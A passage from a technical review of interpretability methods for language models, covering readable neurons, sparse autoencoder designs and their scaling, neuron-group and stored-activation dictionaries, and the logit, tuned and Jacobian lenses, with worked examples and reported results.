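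Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons caused each neuron's strong activations and which later neurons those activations affected, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that even these had only a few modes.

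Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- Given only a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95 percent accuracy. The passages for comparison were random text.
- The judge also simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting in the simulated values repaired 73 percent of the damage that was possible to repair.
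- Text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are much harder to pass than finding a plausible theme in a list of examples, because a description has to work on text its writer hasn't seen. The accuracy figure is the least impressive, because almost any random passage is easy to distinguish from one about Colorado. A harder test would use passages about Utah or Denver. The simulation is more demanding because it requires the right strengths at the right tokens, but it covers only strong activations. The study shows that short descriptions capture much of what neurons do when they activate strongly.

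### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most earlier work judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the output. They read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, a method that expresses a direction in the residual stream as a list of tokens.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". But the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases, so its output has one simple meaning.

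In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons respond to only one kind of input, and the John neuron clearly responds to more than one. This standard is also easiest to apply to neurons whose effects can be expressed in words. A neuron that helps track sentence structure, for instance, might have a clear function that a list of tokens doesn't capture.

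Shone and Dunlap examined two other objections to using neurons as the basis. First, some researchers had found that representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. But when Shone and Dunlap moved neuron outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The second objection was that models spread single facts over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so facts were not spread in the arbitrary way that would make them unreadable.

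### How many neurons a token needs

Even if every neuron were readable, the code could be too long to be useful. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how the code's length changes with model size. For 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, it counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent, the figure from the Goodfire study.

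In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts, showed the same trend to different degrees.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
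|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase comes from depth, since the smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The count per layer still rises roughly sixfold, from about 780 to about 4,600. The test is also somewhat stricter for large models, because their loss is lower and 2.9 percent of it is a smaller amount. Even so, thousands of neurons per layer is more than people usually mean by "a few active features", and the increase with model size makes the whole code of a large model harder to read.

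The headline figure of 7.8 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depends on whether the model's shared expert is counted. This expert processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12 percent.

Their other concern was selectivity. Neurons in experts look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. But each expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, and a neuron tested only on sports articles will seem to be about sports. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping with k-means, a standard algorithm for clustering similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective, which means that much of the apparent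 selectivity in those models came from grouping the tokens. They have not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Cammarata's finding that dense models and mixture-of-experts models seem about equally readable also suggests that routing can't be the whole explanation.

The large counts are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found, because the tasks differ. Predicting the next word in ordinary text draws on all the information the model has about the context, while choosing between "is" and "are" mainly depends on whether the subject is plural. An auditor with a specific question may therefore need to examine only a short list of neurons, but one who wants to find everything a model is representing, including things nobody thought to ask about, has to examine the longer list.

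### What counts as one thing

The 90 percent estimate depends on when two things count as the same. A neuron that responds to the same idiom in English and French could be counted as having one job or two. Cammarata acknowledges this and says the number is only a broad indication. He thinks the important question is why things share a neuron.

How specific a neuron looks also depends on whether its weak activations are counted. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on technologies of the period, such as steam engines. Counting these makes the neuron look less specific, though not arbitrary. In small samples of neurons that he studied more closely, about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

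These judgments can be too generous, because with enough effort people can find a connection between almost any two inputs. A V shape may well explain the cat-and-car neuron, but someone could also invent that explanation after seeing the inputs. One could test it by showing the network V shapes with no cat or car, and cats and cars with the V hidden. The prediction tests are therefore more convincing than percentages based on judgment, but the choice of texts matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens known to cause strange behavior, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. These are closer to the situations in which an auditor would need help, since with ordinary text one can often guess what a model is representing by reading the prompt.

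Other critics accept that many neurons are readable but doubt that this changes much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Their doubts seem reasonable, because describing each neuron doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce a plan or a lie. Cammarata himself says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

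### What would decide between neurons and learned directions

The two sides make different predictions about combinations of neurons. If neurons are in superposition, some features should be represented by no single neuron, and later neurons should read them from a particular combination. The car and dog example was supposed to be such a case. Finding several convincing replacements for it in modern language models would be strong evidence that neurons are the wrong units. A thorough search that found none would count against superposition among neurons.

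Training the same network repeatedly could also help distinguish superposition from recursive generalization as the cause of polysemantic neurons. Under superposition, a network could group unrelated features in many almost equally good ways, so runs from different random starting points should pair different unrelated features. If recursive generalization is the cause, a neuron's uses should be related in every run, and researchers should be able to see each new use develop from an earlier one during training.

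The most useful evidence in practice would be a direct comparison. Researchers could take neurons and SAE atoms from the same layer, describe both with the same agents, and test the descriptions on the same difficult texts. They would also need to match the two for loss. An SAE's code may be much shorter than a list of neurons, but that doesn't help if the model works badly without the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The comparison by Arora and colleagues comes closest, but it covers simple behaviors and measures how few units are needed rather than how well people can understand them.

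Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on their descriptions and outputs, then tested them on practical tasks. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. The classifiers may do better because useful information is spread across many neurons, or because they had labels. Training one classifier on a handful of neurons and another on all of them, with the same labels, would help separate these explanations.

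Even if neurons were clearly the right basis for their own layers, the residual stream would still need explaining. Attention blocks also add to it and have no neurons, so a list of neuron values doesn't fully describe an activation there. And if most neurons in a layer add distinct concepts, the stream has to carry more concepts than it has dimensions, which is again superposition. Cammarata's argument is mainly about whether neurons need untangling. Someone who has only a residual stream activation, without a record of the neurons that contributed to it, still has to find the directions and work out which ones are active.

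## Learned dictionaries as the basis

The residual stream has no neurons to supply directions for describing it. One option is to learn the directions from a large collection of activations. Researchers look for a set of directions that lets them rebuild each activation using only a few of those directions.

### Why principal components fail

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard method for finding directions in data. It first finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. In M dimensions, this gives at most M directions. As Shi and colleagues point out, a layer in superposition has more features than dimensions, so PCA can't give each feature its own direction.

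PCA can fail even when there are enough dimensions, because principal components are always perpendicular and features don't have to be. Take the earlier directions (1, 0) for "dog" and (0.8, 0.6) for "puppy", and suppose their strengths vary independently and by the same amount. The first principal component points halfway between the two and accounts for 90 percent of the variance. The second is perpendicular to the first, so neither component matches "dog" or "puppy". If three independent, equally variable features point 120 degrees apart in a plane, the variance is the same in every direction, so any pair of perpendicular axes can serve as the principal components.

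PCA misses these features because it uses only variances and covariances and ignores sparsity. If the three features are usually active one at a time, most activations lie on three rays from the origin. An overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than dimensions, can have one atom along each ray, whatever the angles between the rays.

### Learning a dictionary by alternation

Classical dictionary learning extends sparse coding by looking for the atoms as well as the codes. If a₁, a₂, … are the recorded activations and zⱼ is the code of aⱼ, the aim is to choose the dictionary D and all the codes to minimize the sum over all activations of

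‖aⱼ − Dzⱼ‖² + λ‖zⱼ‖₁,

with every atom's length fixed at one, so that the method can't lower the penalty just by lengthening the atoms.

Solving for everything at once is hard, so the classical methods alternate between two easier problems:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed. Find the code zⱼ for each activation separately by sparse coding, which minimizes that activation's term in the sum.
2. Hold the codes fixed. Find the dictionary D that minimizes the sum of ‖aⱼ − Dzⱼ‖² over all activations. The penalty drops out because it doesn't depend on D.

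The second problem has a simple solution if we update one atom at a time. To update atom i, we subtract the contributions of all the other atoms from each activation j, which leaves a residual rⱼ. We then multiply each residual by the strength of atom i in that activation, add the results, and rescale the sum to length one. This gives the best new direction for atom i. It moves the atom towards the part that the other atoms don't reconstruct in the activations that use it.

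Neither step can increase the total, so the procedure settles down, but it may settle on a dictionary that is not the best one.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several classical methods on a language model before choosing the sparse autoencoder (SAE). One reason was the computation needed to run a separate search for each of billions of activations. They also worried that the classical methods might be too powerful. A network computes with simple layers, so an elaborate search might recover information from an activation that the network itself can't use. An SAE's encoder is much like one of the network's own layers. This argument for a weaker encoder is plausible, but according to Shi and colleagues, later work repeated it without testing it.

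### How a sparse autoencoder works

The full equations of the SAE that Bricken and colleagues used are

z = ReLU(W(a − c) + b) and â = Dz + c,

where â is the reconstruction of the activation a. The vector c captures what activations have in common, so that no atom has to represent it. Training adjusts W, D, b and c by gradient descent to minimize the average of ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁, while keeping each column of D at length one.

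Bricken and colleagues found it useful to let the encoder vectors (the rows of W) differ from the atoms. Their dictionary had three atoms with similar directions for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits). The matching encoder vectors pointed in less similar directions, which reduced cross-talk between the three. In a replication published with the study, the median cosine similarity between an atom and its encoder vector was only 0.5.

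The training data were activations from a small transformer run on 40 million passages, recorded at 250 tokens from each and shuffled so that every batch mixed many passages. Training took a million steps with 8,192 activations per step, or about 8 billion in all, with no repeats.

Collecting the data becomes a serious engineering problem for large models. Goodfire recorded activations from one layer of the model Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes even after compression. Recording them at 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year on one GPU, so Goodfire used the kind of optimized software that companies use to serve models to customers.

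Researchers also adjust the activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) rescaled them so that settings that worked in one layer would also work in others. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) discarded activations of extreme length, many of them from the first token of a text, because they destabilized training.

### Atoms that never fire

Training an SAE often leaves many atoms dead, meaning inactive on every input. If an atom's score is negative on an input, ReLU outputs zero and passes back no gradient, so that input doesn't change the atom's encoder vector. An atom with a negative score on every input therefore can't recover. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that up to 90 percent of atoms died without countermeasures.

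Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead atoms by resampling them. At four points in training, they looked for atoms that hadn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They pointed each one at an activation the SAE reconstructed badly and gave it a short encoder vector so that it would fire only weakly at first. This helped but caused sudden jumps in the loss.

Gao and colleagues used two gentler measures. They started with W equal to the transpose of D, so that each atom begins by responding to activations that point its way. (The two matrices are free to diverge after that.) They also added an auxiliary loss. If e = a − â is the reconstruction error, the dead atoms with the highest scores produce their own estimate ê of that error, and the total loss becomes

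‖a − â‖² + α‖e − ê‖².

The dead atoms now receive a gradient that pulls them towards whatever the live atoms leave out. With both measures, only 7 percent of the atoms were dead in a dictionary of 16 million. *Qwen-Scope* used the same auxiliary loss with α = 1/32 and had almost no dead atoms. But live atoms aren't necessarily meaningful. Bricken and colleagues found a group of atoms that fired on roughly one token in 10 million. Almost none were interpretable, and the group seemed to be an artifact of training.

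### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The penalty λ‖z‖₁ makes codes sparse, but it also makes the strengths too small. Suppose one feature is active with strength s, and the dictionary contains exactly the right atom. If the code gives that atom strength z, the loss is

(s − z)² + λz,

which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. (If s is below λ/2, the best z is zero.) With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gets a strength of 0.8, although the dictionary is perfect.

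Gao and colleagues measured this shrinkage in trained SAEs. They kept the dictionary and the set of active atoms fixed, and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the best strengths were larger on average than the encoder's. Using the best strengths improved the reconstruction but closed only part of the gap to SAEs trained without the penalty.

Shi and colleagues report a similar result for the Gated SAE, which computes whether an atom is active separately from its strength. Removing shrinkage accounted for a small part of its improvement, and most of the rest came from better directions. The penalty therefore seems to harm the dictionary as well as the codes.

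With ReLU, the encoder needs a bias of −0.5 to filter out cross-talk of up to 0.5, but this bias also subtracts 0.5 from the score of any feature that is present. A longer encoder vector can correct for this at only one feature strength.

### What the newer variants change

The main alternatives to the original SAE change how scores become strengths, how training controls sparsity, or both.

**JumpReLU** gives each atom its own threshold. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and lower scores become zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 1.2 stays at 1.2, whereas ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would reduce it to 0.7. The penalty depends on the number of active atoms, ‖z‖₀, rather than their total strength, so it doesn't push the scores of active atoms down.

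A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active atoms the same, so that count provides no useful gradient for adjusting the threshold. Training therefore uses an approximate gradient based on scores close to the threshold. McDougall and colleagues also replaced the penalty on the count with a penalty on its squared distance from a target, which lets them choose the sparsity in advance.

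**TopK** keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error plus any auxiliary loss. In tests by Gao and colleagues, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity, and the gap grew with dictionary size. Its weakness is that every token gets exactly k atoms, however much or little its activation contains.

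**BatchTopK** applies the limit to a whole batch. With 4,096 activations and k = 50, it keeps the 204,800 largest scores in the batch, so one activation might use 20 atoms and another 200. An activation's code therefore depends on what else is in the batch. Encoding a single activation after training requires a fixed cut-off instead, which makes the encoder resemble JumpReLU with one shared threshold.

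**Matryoshka SAEs** put the dictionary's atoms in a fixed order and train nested sets of them together, such as the first 1,000 atoms, the first 10,000 and the whole dictionary. The training loss adds up the sets' reconstruction errors, so each set learns to reconstruct the activations without the later atoms.

Matryoshka SAEs are designed this way because sparsity can favor the wrong atoms. If a red triangle appears often, using one "red triangle" atom is sparser than using separate atoms for "red" and "triangle". A specialized atom can also activate in place of a general one in some contexts, a failure known as absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE, the early atoms must reconstruct the activation without the later, more specialized ones, so they have to stay general.

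Shi and colleagues report that on the model Gemma 2 2B, this design reduced an absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, but also lowered explained variance by two percentage points. The score measures absorption in atoms that detect a word's first letter. On models trained to play board games, where researchers know what the true features should be, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other types. The nested order is an assumption about how concepts are organized, so it probably helps most when the network's features run from general to specific.

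It isn't clear which variant is best overall, because published comparisons differ in dictionary size, tuning and choice of metric. Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee more interpretable atoms. Gated SAEs often reconstructed activations as well as the original design with half as many active atoms, but people in a blinded comparison found the atoms from both designs about equally interpretable.

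### From one layer to GPT-4

Before turning to dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without superposition. They forced the neurons to fire sparsely, in some cases only one at a time, but many neurons still responded to unrelated things.

A small, artificial example suggests that making a network sparse isn't enough to make each neuron respond to a single feature. Suppose four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each determine a different next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict A's token perfectly but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore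 favors the mixed neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

They then trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms, and studied one with 4,096 atoms in detail. Its atoms included ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude read a description of an atom and judged whether particular tokens were likely to follow when the atom fired. The median accuracy was 74 percent for atoms and 53 percent for neurons. Guessing would give 50 percent.

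As a control, the researchers also trained SAEs on a transformer with random weights. In a different automated test, in which Claude predicted when an atom fires, the atoms from this transformer had a higher median score than those from the trained one. Many of them responded to only one token, which made them easy to describe. An atom can therefore be interpretable because of patterns in the text, without revealing anything the network has learned.

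Two studies in 2024 extended the method to commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published that May, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet, although only about 12 million atoms in the largest were alive. Some atoms responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, even though the SAE's training data contained only text. This is better evidence that atoms can capture something more general than particular tokens.

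Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-atom dictionary on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Reconstruction error fell smoothly as dictionaries grew, and larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activation in GPT-4, it preserved 98.2 percent of the model's performance on a common measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activation to zero. But the resulting loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. The second comparison is more informative, because setting the whole residual stream to zero is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. It indicates that even this very large dictionary left out a lot of what GPT-4 uses.

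### Open dictionaries since 2024

The dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4 describe closed models, so most outside researchers rely on open collections. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. *Llama Scope* (2024) covered every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly combined existing techniques and applied them to newer models.

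| Study or collection | Network | Atoms per dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Up to 16 million |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K and 128K |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16K to 1 million |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 32K to 128K |

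Gemma Scope 2 has the widest dictionaries of these open collections. Its dictionaries have up to 256K atoms at every layer of five Gemma 3 models, and up to a million for the residual stream at four layers of each model. The SAEs combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training and an extra penalty on atoms that fire too often. This penalty can eliminate atoms active on more than 10 percent of tokens. McDougall and colleagues say they are now less excited about research into new SAE architectures than about using SAEs on real problems.

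*Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen model that unexpectedly switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The researchers ranked the dictionary's atoms by activation strength and found a strongly active one for Chinese text. Suppressing it kept the answer in English. They also trained the model further with a penalty on such atoms to make the switching rarer. An atom can be useful for this without exactly matching one of the network's features, so these results are stronger evidence that the method is useful than that the dictionary is correct.

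Fewer dictionaries are available for larger models. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* introduced one for Llama 3.3 70B, which is more than twice the size of the largest model in Gemma Scope 2. The resources required are a major obstacle, since an SAE can be bigger than the model it describes. For example, the largest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have almost 5 billion parameters.

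### Building features from groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, build their atoms out of the network's own neurons. They record the neuron values in one MLP block as a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as

A ≈ FY.

Each column of F is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and each column of Y gives the strengths of these groups at one token. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) because it allows negative weights in F but not negative strengths in Y.

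Like classical dictionary learning, SNMF alternates between two updates. It computes the best F for a fixed Y using an exact formula, and it updates Y with F fixed by multiplying each entry by a nonnegative factor chosen to reduce the error, so the strengths stay nonnegative. It also sets all but the largest weights in each column of F to zero. This limits how many neurons make up a feature, whereas an SAE's sparsity limits how many features are active at once. Multiplying a column of F by the block's output matrix W₂ gives the feature's direction in the residual stream.

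Shafran and colleagues tested SNMF on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. A language model described each feature and wrote sentences that did or didn't involve the described concept. More than 75 percent of the features matched the relevant sentences better than the neutral ones. SNMF did about as well as the public SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, or better, and it beat SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of atoms. It was also better at steering what a model wrote than both the public SAEs and a standard method that uses labeled examples.

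Matching relevant sentences better than neutral ones is a fairly weak test, and comparing the methods on equal data favors SNMF because SAEs usually need much more data than it had. The steering result is stronger evidence because it tests how the features affect the model's output. With only 100 to 400 features for thousands of neurons, SNMF gives a coarse summary of a layer and is not meant to find more features than there are dimensions.

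The groups are also relevant to the dispute over individual neurons. Features for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons and differed in a few others. This suggests that some concepts depend on combinations of neurons, although it doesn't show that later neurons use those combinations.

### Using stored activations as atoms

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary without training. Its atoms are activations that the model produced on a sample of text, rescaled to length one. The algorithm goes through the sample and reconstructs each new activation from a few atoms already in the dictionary. If the squared error is above a chosen threshold, it adds the activation as a new atom, so a lower threshold gives a larger dictionary.

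Encoding uses matching pursuit, a search that picks one atom at a time, so there is no encoder to train. Building a dictionary takes about 1 percent of the time and data needed to train an SAE. For GPT-2 Small, it took an average of 8 minutes, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. After collecting the activations, Leask and colleagues could build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a single consumer GPU.

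The saving usually comes with lower quality. On two small Pythia models, ITDA preserved the models' predictions better than the original ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. For the two large Llama models, the researchers gave examples of interpretable atoms but ran no benchmarks because of the compute required.

Each atom is labeled with the text and token that produced it, but the label can be misleading. One atom came from the token "a" but responded to offers of help with homework. A more basic problem with treating atoms as features is that if activations are sums of several features, the stored activations used as atoms are generally sums too. An activation from a picture of a dog on grass would contain both "dog" and "grass". ITDA can rebuild other activations from such mixtures, but it has no step that separates them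 into individual features.

The labels make it easy to compare networks, since the same text and token can appear in two dictionaries even when the activations aren't comparable. Leask and colleagues used the overlap between dictionaries to match corresponding layers in separately trained copies of GPT-2. The matches were correct 88 percent of the time for the small version and 89 percent for the medium one, compared with 69 and 61 percent for CKA, a widely used similarity measure.

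### How many atoms to use

Researchers have to choose an SAE's number of atoms before training, without knowing how many features the network has. They often pick a multiple of the activation's dimension that their compute allows. *Qwen-Scope* used 16 times the dimension for most models and 64 times for some.

A dictionary that is too small will miss features, especially rare ones. As Bricken and colleagues widened theirs, they kept finding new atoms that fired less often, even at 131,072 atoms for a layer with 512 neurons. Finding rare features also takes more data. A feature that appears once in a million tokens has about 8,000 examples among 8 billion activations, but one that appears once in 10 billion may have none.

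A dictionary can keep improving on both reconstruction error and sparsity after it has an atom for every feature. Suppose we add a fourth atom at d₁ + d₂ to the three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ at 120 degrees. The new atom also has length one. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, the original dictionary needs two atoms with a total strength of 2, while the larger one needs only the new atom at strength 1. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, and the larger dictionary has the sparser code, even though the network still has only three features.

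Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with enough atoms could reconstruct every activation using just one atom each, by covering all possible directions. Such a dictionary would score perfectly without explaining anything about the activations. Their error curves level off towards a value above zero, but they suggest this could reflect noise or other structure in the activations, so the plateau doesn't establish the number of features either.

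There may be no single correct number of features. A network might represent dogs in general, particular breeds, and particular breeds in particular settings, and it isn't obvious which of these should count as separate features. Wider dictionaries often split a broad atom into narrower ones, and both versions can be useful. The size of a dictionary therefore shouldn't be read as a count of features. Google DeepMind said that many of the more than 30 million atoms in the original Gemma Scope probably overlap.

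A more practical approach is to check whether a finding depends on the dictionary's width. At four layers of each Gemma 3 model, Gemma Scope 2 includes residual stream dictionaries with 16K, 64K, 256K and a million atoms, so researchers can look for the same concept at each width.

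## Words as the basis

The atoms in a learned dictionary come without labels, so researchers have to study the texts that activate each one to work out what it represents, if anything. A language model's vocabulary is a ready-made list of labels, and the model has a vector for every entry. To predict the next token, it multiplies the final residual stream vector by an output matrix, W_U, which has one row per token. If earlier layers represent concepts along related directions, researchers can use those directions as a basis whose labels they know in advance.

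### The logit lens

In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed applying the output matrix directly to activations from earlier layers. This is the logit lens, named after the logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. For an activation h, the scores are

W_U norm(h),

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation.

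The logit lens treats the remaining layers as if they did nothing. This is a fair approximation near the end of the model, where only a few layers have yet to add to the residual stream. In earlier layers, the model may store a concept along a direction that later layers have yet to convert into the output direction. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars and then name its color. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but less than 58 percent of the way through the model it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

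The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a linear map and a constant vector, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction. On the Mars prompt, its top word was "red" from 38 percent of the way through the model, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The training rewards predicting the answer from any clue in the activation, whereas a researcher wants to know what the model has represented so far. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output came entirely from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

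### How the Jacobian lens works

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in the same paper in July 2026. The lens uses derivatives instead of a trained correction, and it is a complete example of the four steps.

For the representation map, they estimate how an activation affects the model's final layer. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, showing how a tiny change in each entry of the activation h at layer ℓ and position t would change each entry of the final vector at position t′. They average it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

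J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all texts and all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t.

In any one text, the derivatives depend on what the model is using a concept for, but the average keeps what is common across contexts. The average includes later positions because a model often represents a concept well before it outputs the word.

The basis comes from multiplying this matrix by the output matrix. Row w of W_U J_ℓ is the direction v_w for token w.

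A two-dimensional example shows how the J-lens differs from the logit lens. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" along (1, 0), while the output row for the token "spider" is (0, 1). In half of all contexts, a later layer copies the first coordinate into the second. The logit lens gives the activation (1, 0) a "spider" score of 0. The derivative of the second final coordinate with respect to the first is 1 in half the contexts and 0 in the others, so its average is 0.5. The J-lens direction for "spider" is therefore (0.5, 1), which gives the same activation a score of 0.5.

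Encoding takes the inner product of the activation with each v_w. (The full readout also applies the model's final rescaling and turns the scores into probabilities.) Decomposition looks for weights c_w ≥ 0, at most k of them above zero, that minimize

‖h − Σ c_w v_w‖².

Gurnee and colleagues solved this approximately with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit that picks directions one at a time and adjusts the weights by gradient steps. They chose k by finding the point at which another token direction would improve the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. This happened at a median of around 25 directions in the middle layers and almost immediately in the first third of the model. The 10 percent ceiling on the variance these directions explain is also measured relative to random directions.

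The words can be important even if they account for a low share of the variance. In the two-dimensional example, the activation contains only "spider", but the best multiple of (0.5, 1) accounts for only 20 percent of its squared length. As with linear probes, the direction used to read a concept can differ from the one used to store it. This difference could account for some of the missing variance, but probably not most of it, because much of what a model represents has little to do with words it might output.

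### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one word for another inside the activation. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the directions for the original word and its replacement. The activation's coordinates along them are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. If c′ is c with its two entries exchanged, the new activation is

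h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

Everything outside the plane of the two directions stays the same.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens gives "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that fits the new word in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on Haiku 4.5.

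In the median case, swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers directly. This is evidence against the swap working only because the "spider" direction happens to contain some of the "8" direction, since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split each representation into a combination of 25 token directions and a remainder. The token part typically had only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers stopped later layers from moving the concept back into the token directions. This is strong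 evidence that the small part of an activation that words can describe plays a large role in multi-step reasoning, though the test covers only concepts with one-token names. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and a question about it, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" only at the question's tokens. The model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens gave "Spanish" about equally often in every version of the task.

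### Cleaner Jacobians

The J-lens has trouble in early layers too. Its readouts in the first third of the model are mostly noise, which could mean either that nothing there corresponds to words or that the method fails to find it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides evidence for the second explanation. A Jacobian from an early layer passes backward through almost the whole model, and errors can build up along the way. The R-lens reduces them with the approach behind RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues used to find neuron circuits. It changes three parts of the derivative calculation:

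- It treats the divisor in each normalization step as a constant.
- It does the same for the nonlinear factor in SiLU, so that SiLU acts as multiplication by a fixed number.
- Where a gated neuron multiplies two values, it gives each half the credit for the product.

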